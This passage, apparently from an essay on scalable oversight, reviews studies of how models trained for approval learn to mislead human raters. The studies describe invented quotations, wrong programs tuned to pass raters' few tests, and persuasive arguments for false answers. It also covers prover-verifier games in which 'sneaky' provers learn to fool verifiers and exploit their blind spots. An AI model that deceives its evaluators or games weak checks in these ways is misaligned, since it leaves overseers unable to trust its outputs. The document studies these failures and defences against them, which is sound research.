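Finally, lying carries no penalty. A speaker with a bad case who gets caught loses only a request that the listener would have rejected anyway. Suppose instead that acceptance is worth 1 to him and getting caught carries a penalty of F. If she checks one of two facts at random, a lie about one of them succeeds half the time, so a liar loses on average when F is more than 1. If every speaker responds to this incentive, the listener makes no mistakes, even with a single check. When checks are unreliable, though, some honest speakers are also penalized. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), which studies people reporting their own ability, finds that noisy checks make honest reporting much harder to achieve. It remains possible with "negative grades", but this requires more checking, less accurate grades or both.

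## What raters lose when evidence persuades but cannot be checked in time

The employer could check only one score, but could do so accurately with a single call. Many people who judge AI models' answers, by contrast, have all the evidence but no time to read it, so their verdicts come to depend on how convincing the answer sounds.

### Three minutes for a long passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to raters when a developer trains a model to win their approval. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Raters saw the argument and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the second,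 the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test inputs.

The raters were well suited to the work. The 35 people who judged the arguments were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten who judged the programs were engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round.

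Training rewarded the model for outputs that such raters would probably approve. For the passages, the team tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Each programming problem had about 34 tests, and the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest. Raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

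| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

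The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups. For the programs, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first row, errors rose much more than approval did, so raters must also have rejected more correct answers. They ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

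The raters tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540).

The model had learned to write better arguments for wrong answers. It invented quotations even before training, but raters often noticed that these were irrelevant or nonsensical, and after training the inventions were more convincing. In one case the model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up figures, and a rater noted that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". A text search would expose these inventions, but it would not flag the real fragments that the model had picked because they seemed to support the wrong answer. The trained model also contradicted itself less, whereas before training an argument might begin by defending one answer and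 end by defending the other.

Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on their tests.

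As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness. For instance, they rewarded a program only if it passed every official test. This training did make the model better at the tasks, and raters' acceptance of its wrong outputs rose much less.

### Whether ordinary training was to blame

A later attempt to repeat part of this work failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the passage task received the passage, and that the model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model without that information can't learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by sounding right. In their rerun, the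 model came to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then corrected the setup that used the general-preference reward by switching to a newer model that could read long texts, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and letting the model reason before it answered. Training now raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50 percent in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy didn't fall, but it barely rose above chance.

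*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters often have no time to check a long reference, and that many developers also shorten long inputs. The team's paper had mentioned neither choice, and its readers assumed the setup was standard.

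The critique is a good reason not to use the size of the effect to predict what would happen in ordinary training. It weakens the finding about raters less, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and the raters in that study had the full passage. They still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers because they had no time to use the passage. The corrected experiment also suggests a remedy, since the model became more accurate once the reward model could compare its answers with the evidence.

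Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They write that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behavior in commercial products. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern on other tasks. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of a model's responses after it was trained on feedback, a much larger share than before. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

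### Explanations and the cost of checking

Researchers spent years testing whether an AI system's explanations help people decide when to follow its advice, and the results looked contradictory. Fok and Weld (2023) reconciled them in *In Search of Verifiability* by proposing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

They listed 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the pair did no better. In five, it did allow verification, and the pair did better. In the other three, the pair also did better, but it did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

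Fok and Weld compare the useful kind of explanation to a certificate for a problem in NP. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Most explanations in the literature instead show which inputs influenced the AI. Highlighting the cheerful phrases in a film review shows why the AI called the review positive, but the reviewer may later pan the film. For "Where was Albert Einstein born?", highlighting lets a person check the answer if it marks a sentence in a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace.

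When people can verify answers, even a poor adviser is useful. Suppose someone labels 80 percent of pictures correctly. An AI labels only 10 percent correctly, but she can always tell which ones. If she accepts those answers and labels the rest herself with her usual accuracy, she gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent, right.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how much the effort of checking matters. Their 731 participants had to find the one true exit among four in a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose error rate was usually one in five. When the advice was wrong, the path the AI gave as its explanation went through a wall.

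Showing people a highlighted path made them accept the AI's wrong advice less often in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A small maze is easy to check without help, so the path saves little effort, but in a large maze it saves a lot. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") contains the same information but takes far longer to follow, and people who got one accepted wrong advice about as often as people who got no explanation. When the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

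Participants also accepted wrong advice less often when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain from checking, so gullibility alone doesn't explain why they follow bad advice.

There are reasons to be cautious about this theory. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were in, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they put two studies of written arguments about long texts on opposite sides, one with fixed arguments and one where people could question the AI. They also acknowledge that an explanation can help without verifying anything if it exposes absurd reasoning, just as a doctor should distrust a lung cancer diagnosis when the AI has highlighted something outside the lung. The maze experiments were also unusually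 favorable to checking because every wrong answer came with a visible error, unlike the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared explanations that highlighted important features, explanations that showed similar examples, and explanations that did both. With 274 participants, they found no evidence that any of these led to better use of the AI's advice than no explanation. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice, which suggests that an explanation can be easy to understand without helping people check the answer.

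Casolin and colleagues also point out a flaw in the way many studies count errors. A person who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so a study should record her answer before she sees the advice. This matters most for absolute figures and less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups, as in the first maze experiment.

### Persuaders who may be lying

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had no way to check a persuader's claims. Participants took a ten-question quiz for money, choosing between two answers each time. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned a bonus for success or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer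 or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful, but they were not allowed to search the web.

| Persuader | Right answers when it argued for the truth | Right answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's honest arguments helped listeners more than people's did, and its dishonest ones did more harm. The average of its two results is about 69 percent, slightly below the score of people who worked alone. So when the speaker was as likely to mislead as to inform, even well-made arguments were worth nothing to a listener who couldn't check them. A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, had similar results. People scored 75.3 percent alone, 83.6 percent with honest arguments and 57.8 percent with dishonest ones.

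Listeners went along with Claude on 89 percent of the questions where it was honest but only 46 percent of those where it wasn't, presumably because they knew some of the answers. They also learned as they went. Their compliance with its dishonest arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their compliance with its honest ones didn't fall significantly. To learn this way, they had to catch Claude being dishonest at least once, which is harder when the subject is unfamiliar.

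Why Claude was more persuasive is less clear. Its side of a chat averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for people, and it used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Statistically, these certainty words accounted for part of its advantage.

Citations can have a similar effect on people who don't open them. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, participants read a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. They reported more trust when there were citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, but checking may not be the cause, since people who already doubt an answer are probably more likely to open its sources. The experiment also measured reported trust, and someone can trust an answer more without acting on it. Still, a random citation shouldn't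 raise trust at all, and links that load but don't support the claim are common in AI reports.

### Specialists before and after they saw evidence

Experts might do better. Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published on the subjects they were to check. AI systems wrote research reports on questions the students had proposed, and each student chose the three they felt surest of verifying. The students then judged a sample of important or risky claims from each chosen report.

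About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. To make a false claim, the team took a real sentence from a report and added the kind of mistake AI systems make, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. Confirming that their own change had introduced an error was much easier than checking a sentence from scratch. The team chose narrow claims with explicit citations as the true ones and confirmed each against its source, first with a language model and then by hand. The students knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay. When they later learned how the team had made the claims, they agreed with 99.3 percent of the verdicts.

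Working unaided, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8 percent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84 percent, because 120 were false. The students made 56 mistakes, at most 23 of them on true claims, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the false claims, or 28 to 47 percent.

In three more rounds, the students saw an AI agent's verdict on each claim, along with its reasons and evidence, and decided whether to change their own verdict. They knew that the agent could be wrong.

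| Round | What the students saw | Hidden claims judged correctly | Share of total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The report and whatever they found themselves | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| First audit | Evidence from a general search agent using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| Second audit | Evidence from a purpose-built checking agent using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 7.7% |
| Third audit | Evidence from the same checking agent using GPT-5 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

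By the end they had made only 13 mistakes, so they can have accepted at most 11 percent of the false claims.

In the first audit, the agent alone was right on 73 percent of the hidden claims, so the students and the agent together did better than either did alone. The students accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent had been right, and kept their own verdict in 19 of the 23 where only they had been right. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. Comparing the evidence helped them choose between the two verdicts, but it didn't lead them to anything that both sides had missed.

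The agents also got stronger between rounds, and the students were looking at the same claims for a second, third and fourth time. From the second audit on, the students had to write down their reasons for any change. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would have come from a second look alone. The agents were also working toward correct verdicts. An agent rewarded whenever a student accepted its verdict might have learned to write reasons like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

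### What a verdict is worth without a check

A rater who has no time to check answers can no longer reject false ones without also rejecting true ones. The rater needs a reason to reject an answer, such as a path that crosses a wall or a program that fails a test. Wen and colleagues' raters often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. The raters could have refused to approve anything they hadn't fully checked, but then they would have rejected most of the correct programs too.

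Raters' confidence also becomes a poor guide to whether they are right. After training, they said they were 100 percent sure of more wrong arguments than before. For wrong programs, mainly the 75 percent ratings increased, perhaps because raters knew that programs often contain hidden bugs. The payment scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure", so these figures aren't true probabilities. But Huang and colleagues' students also reported high confidence in the round where they got four in ten hidden claims wrong.

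A developer can no longer use the ratings to tell a better model from a more convincing one. In the programming task, approval rose by 14 points while the programs hardly improved. Asking more raters might not reveal the problem. Two raters' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth (1 is perfect agreement), so raters shared some of their mistakes. Wen and colleagues add that a developer who reads a few outputs herself may be misled in the same way.

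A bare rating also leaves nothing for anyone else to check. If a rater marks an answer "correct, 75 percent", a second rater who disagrees has to start again from the passage. Huang and colleagues store the reasons and evidence with every verdict, so that a later checker can dispute a particular step. This reduced the number of claims that needed a specialist's attention from 361 of the 621 in their test set in the first audit to 247 in the second and 182 in the third. Even mistaken reasons are worth keeping. Wen and colleagues learned how the model had misled people partly by reading raters' comments on why they had believed it.

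### What persuasion is good for

Raters also need a good explanation to accept a true answer. When Wen and colleagues trained their model on true correctness in the passage task, it chose the right answer more often, but the training did not reward its arguments. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". This is a failure of completeness, because the raters had no evidence they could recognize as good in three minutes.

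Explanations can also tell a checker where to look. People didn't have to trust the AI about the path that turned blue in the maze, because they could see that it crossed a wall. If a lawyer explains why clause 31 matters, her client may not need to read the other thirty-nine pages as carefully, provided the client then reads clause 31.

Some explanations have purposes other than helping someone judge a single answer. Fok and Weld mention finding faults in a model, auditing it for regulators, and learning from a system that knows more than its users do. They add that if an AI is much more accurate than the person it advises, an explanation that gets her to follow its advice will improve her results even if she checks nothing. That benefit depends on the AI's accuracy, which someone else must already have established by other means.

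Fok and Weld cite four conditions, drawn from psychologists' research on group problem solving, under which one member's correct answer persuades the others. The group must share a language or a system of rules, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who can't solve it must know enough to recognize a correct solution. The member who has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, though a model trained only for approval may lack the motivation.

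## Training models to produce evidence that can be checked

A developer who rewards a model for winning raters' approval gets evidence that raters approve of, whether or not they can check it. To get evidence that raters can check, the developer has to reward something else, such as passing a test that false claims fail. Such a test already exists for some tasks, and for others researchers have tried to train the test and the model together.

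### Why the verifier should move first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two neural networks in a game about yes-or-no questions. The more powerful network, the prover, sends the other, the verifier, a message about each question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. The two networks therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes, which encourages completeness, and compete when it is no, which encourages soundness.

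In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. Nobody told the networks how to communicate, but the prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated was easy to deceive.

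The result depends on which side commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, half the true answers are yes, and the verifier can't tell which without help. The prover then does best by sending messages that carry no information, because the verifier learns to use informative messages, including to answer no. The prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Uninformative messages leave p at 50 percent, so the loss is 0.69 on every question. Messages that move p to 90 percent for half the questions and 10 percent for the rest raise the average loss to 1.20.

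If the verifier commits to a check first, the prover can only look for the evidence that check is most likely to accept. The prover will exploit any weakness in the check, so the verifier should choose one that no false claim can pass, if one exists. The employer in Glazer and Rubinstein's model also committed first, announcing her threshold of ⅔ before the applicant spoke.

The verifier also has to commit before it sees the question. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders:

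| Order | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Verifier chooses before both the prover and the question (two orders) | Nothing, in theory |
| Both choose at once, then see the question | The verifier may ignore the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| Prover, then verifier, then question | The prover sends useless messages |
| Verifier chooses after seeing the question (four orders) | The verifier can adopt the rule "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right this time, and learns no check |

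In the first row, the players reach a stable outcome exactly when they have found a complete and sound check. In practice, neither network's strategy is fixed, because training adjusts both a little at a time. Anil and colleagues proved that this process can approach the right outcome in a very simple game, but not that it does in general.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions to school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to language models. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and used grade-school word problems whose answers they knew. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had three steps:

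1. The team trained the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it scored right ones higher than wrong ones.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that gave it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.
3. They put the prover's new solutions into the verifier's training mixture, reset both models and started again.

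A trick that fooled the verifier in one round thus became a training example for the next. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the project, shows how the tricks changed. In its example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly calculates Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is right, but it uses 5 instead of 3 when calculating Shawna's age.

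The choice of reward affected how easily helpful and sneaky solutions could be told apart. One version gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the prover's role, however convincing it was. Under that version, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to distinguish by style, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of checking the mathematics. They preferred a version that gave more weight to convincing the verifier, and with it a small model could no longer tell the two kinds apart by the last round.

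When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions became hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the training rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues don't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

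They then asked 75 people to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgments. For comparison, they had also trained a prover for correct answers alone. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging this prover's solutions after heavy training as after lighter training. But people judged the helpful prover's final solutions about as accurately as those from before training.

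The helpful prover gave up some accuracy for this, improving about half as much as the prover trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as 60 percent correct for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax, where legibility means how easily a reader can check a solution.

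The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People judged them less accurately in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or practice could have affected the results.

Kirchner and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, trained a model against a checker weaker than itself. But Kirchner and colleagues also used an answer key to determine the reward, and trained each new verifier on the previous prover's deceptions. Their results therefore support only the conclusion that, when a developer already knows the answers, training against a small model can make correct solutions easier for people to check. They hoped this improvement would carry over to questions without known answers, but they didn't test this.

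### One model to solve, another to explain

The legibility tax may arise because a model's working has to both help it find the answer and be easy to check. Requiring every line to be easy to check could make the answer harder to find. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to rewrite the working as a clear proof.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone, then a translator that turned its solutions into a form a smaller verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version, which had access to the right answer, wrote convincing proofs of wrong answers.

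| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it barely reduced accuracy. The prover in the ordinary game had no room to reason before it wrote its proof, which makes the comparison with that game less fair. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of the prover's low score. They also used small, old models. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did no human tests, so it is unclear whether people find the translations easier to check.

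Like certificates in general, a translation needn't show how the solver reached its answer. But if the answer is wrong and the translator has to keep it, the translation is in effect an argument for a falsehood, so the user still depends on the verifier to reject it.

### Learning to convince a fixed verifier

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train only the prover. The verifier is a hand-written program that has been proved sound. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to this verifier that the answer is correct, in one message or over several rounds of questions.

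The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every prover, but the model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average, over questions like those it trained on. Let β be the share of such questions on which the model convinces the verifier, and let s be the soundness error, the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Because at most a share s of the questions can end in an accepted wrong answer, the model is right on at least β − s of them.

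A student who has just received the answer 42 to an algebra problem can't tell from the model's 90 percent benchmark score whether that answer is correct. With a sound verifier he can check the answer, and if the verifier rejects it, he can ask again or try another model.

Greatest common divisors, for example, have a simple certificate. To show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a prover can give the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6, and the verifier can confirm that 6 divides both. Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors and prove them. According to *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Papernotes' summary of their paper, the model's best rate of convincing the verifier was 96 percent.

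Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own exchanges with the verifier, and training reinforces the accepted ones. The second method needs no example transcripts, but the model must already succeed sometimes, because it learns only from accepted exchanges. A developer can therefore start with transcript learning and switch to reinforcement learning later.

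Transcripts can be hard to get when proofs are hard to find, but working backwards sometimes helps. For certificates like Pratt's, where the hard part is factoring p − 1, Amit and colleagues suggest choosing the factors first. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 is 42, and adding 1 gives 43, which is prime. A developer who repeats this with larger factors gets large primes with p − 1 already factored. The model may do badly on the primes users ask about unless the training primes resemble them.

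Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But if the verifier in training only compares the final answer with a key, the model learns to give correct answers without learning to supply evidence that a user, who has no key, could check. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover this way, rewarding only correctness, and its solutions became harder to check.

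### When the verifier is learned too

For most tasks, nobody has written a sound verifier, so Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use problems with known answers to train the verifier to question the prover. They also found that Anil and colleagues' earlier theorem about the order of moves relies on restrictions, such as a prover that always sends the same message for the same problem. Without these restrictions, a stable outcome of the game need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

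Hammond and Adam-Day restore the link by scoring the players on the worst case instead of the average. A verifier that judges nearly every program correctly can have an excellent average score even if one kind of faulty program always fools it, but its worst-case score would be very bad. The worst case is much harder to train for because a developer has only a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments did not use the more advanced training methods that their theory calls for.

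In one experiment, a verifier too weak to tell whether two small graphs were the same learned to do so almost perfectly by questioning a prover. A simple way to do this is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could receive a message but not ask questions did not improve.

The second experiment was closer to real use. GPT-4o tried to convince GPT-4o-mini that Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs had a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best forms of questioning raised accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. Some of that advantage may have come from a flaw in the training, since a revised procedure made the verifier trained alone much more accurate too.

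To look for blind spots, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten exchanges about each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. With most forms of questioning, there were fewer such programs than when the verifier worked alone. But this tests soundness on only one set of programs and with one prover, whereas Amit and colleagues' verifier comes with a proof of soundness for every input and every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods should not "be understood as guaranteeing safety".

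Zhang and colleagues point out that prover-verifier games and self-proving models also differ in when the checking happens. Researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to train models, and the user may never see the verifier. A self-proving model has to convince its verifier every time somebody uses it.

### Rewarding quotation

A text search is a fixed verifier for ordinary language, although it verifies only a narrow property. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses one in Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to quote Wikipedia from memory, whereas GopherCite could copy from documents it was given.

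For each question, the model writes several answers. A program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that appear verbatim in Wikipedia. The developers then pair a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and train the model to prefer the first, without using human raters.

A Llama 2 model's score rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 25.7 to 59.2 percent when the model continued passages of text. Its scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 percent, even though the training hadn't rewarded truth. The Quote-Tuning team attributes this gain to Wikipedia's reliability.

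A false sentence can score highly. If a model joins two quotations of 100 characters each, about different people, into one false sentence, the result contains 176 strings of 25 characters. Only 24 of them cross the join, so the sentence scores at least 86 percent. The team acknowledges that the score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, although a few long ones would be preferable. The score covers only wording, the second of the five checks on a quotation, so the reader still has to find the right page and judge support herself.

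### Blind spots in a learned verifier

A prover rewarded by a learned verifier has many chances to find the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack their finished verifiers, and verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute stayed vulnerable until the fourth round. Larger models make mistakes too. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged model-written proofs with accuracies from 81 to 92 percent. Such averages may overstate a verifier's reliability, since training pushes the prover toward the errors the verifier misses. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that a model can give different verdicts when asked about the same proof several times, so a prover that can resubmit a wrong proof may eventually get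 it accepted.

Kirchner and colleagues argue that a verifier only has to withstand provers of the kind that people will use it on. By that standard, more rounds of training and a larger verifier helped. After the initial round, none of their attacks broke a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. They add that no simple test could show that a verifier withstands all provers of that kind, and a stronger model next year would be a different kind of prover.

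A learned verifier can also be sound by construction. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is right. Training eliminates every rule that misjudges an example, and the verifier accepts a proof only if all the remaining rules accept it. The right rule is never eliminated, so the verifier never accepts a faulty proof. However, it rejects some good proofs until it has seen enough examples, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of rules. A network with only 100 binary parameters can represent about 10³⁰ rules, so the method is impractical for a language model.

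*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies provers that adapt to the verifier's earlier verdicts. It proves guarantees for a verifier that checks each step before the next one begins. During training, however, this verifier has to consult an oracle that can identify which steps are correct, such as another lawyer when it is checking a lawyer's argument.

The games also produce a model that has practiced deception. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training models to be as persuasive as possible, even toward other models, could lead to people being manipulated. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's subtle errors to train models that criticize other models' work. Both points seem right, and a developer could reduce the danger by keeping the sneaky prover as a separate model. In Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment, one model played both roles, and only the prompt differed between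 them.

### Tasks without a formal check

A fixed verifier avoids these problems but needs an exactly defined task. Chen and colleagues note that self-proving models cover only computations that already have interactive proofs. Their own protocols extend such proofs to robust tasks that include human judgments. Amit and colleagues relax the requirement differently, with a definition that allows approximate answers, such as a count of primes that is off by no more than a set amount. The tenant could not use either extension to find out whether clause 31 overrides clause 9.2.

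A fixed verifier can also fail if its soundness proof or its code contains an error. If the code had a bug like the one in Lean's kernel, training would reward a prover for exploiting it as much as for a valid proof. But a bug in a program is easier to fix than a blind spot in a network, because developers can find the faulty line, correct it and check the correction.

### A drift toward easy claims

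Even a perfect check can lead to useless reports if the prover decides what to claim. Suppose a developer rewards a model for every cited claim in the council's flood report that passes. A claim about the right height for the barrier passes 60 percent of the time, and one about the year the council was founded passes 99 percent of the time. Unless the developer rewards the first claim at least 1.65 times as much when it passes, training will favor reports filled with claims like the second, which would be useless even though every citation might be good.

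Quote-Tuning shows a mild version of this. On TruthfulQA, the share of informative answers fell from 92.0 to 89.5 percent, and its developers noticed that the model declined to answer more often. An answer may also be right but impossible to argue for. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. Training that rewards only accepted proofs gives a model no incentive to learn such answers. Developers may also neglect tasks like these if they put most of their effort into tasks they can check automatically.

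The obvious remedy is to stop the prover from choosing the claim. In Kirchner and colleagues' game and in self-proving models, the question is fixed, so a model can't swap it for an easier one. Before a model starts a report, the council could list the questions it needs answered and count a missing answer as a failure. Raters could also score usefulness separately from support, as GopherCite's did. But the council may not know in advance which questions matter, and a persuasive model can also influence raters' judgments of usefulness.

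Kim and Lee's separation of the solver from the translator suggests a way to keep correct answers that nobody can prove. Training can reward the solver for being right and the translator for producing output that can be checked, so a correct answer still earns its reward when it lacks a proof. The user would then receive some answers without certificates, and the system would need to label them.
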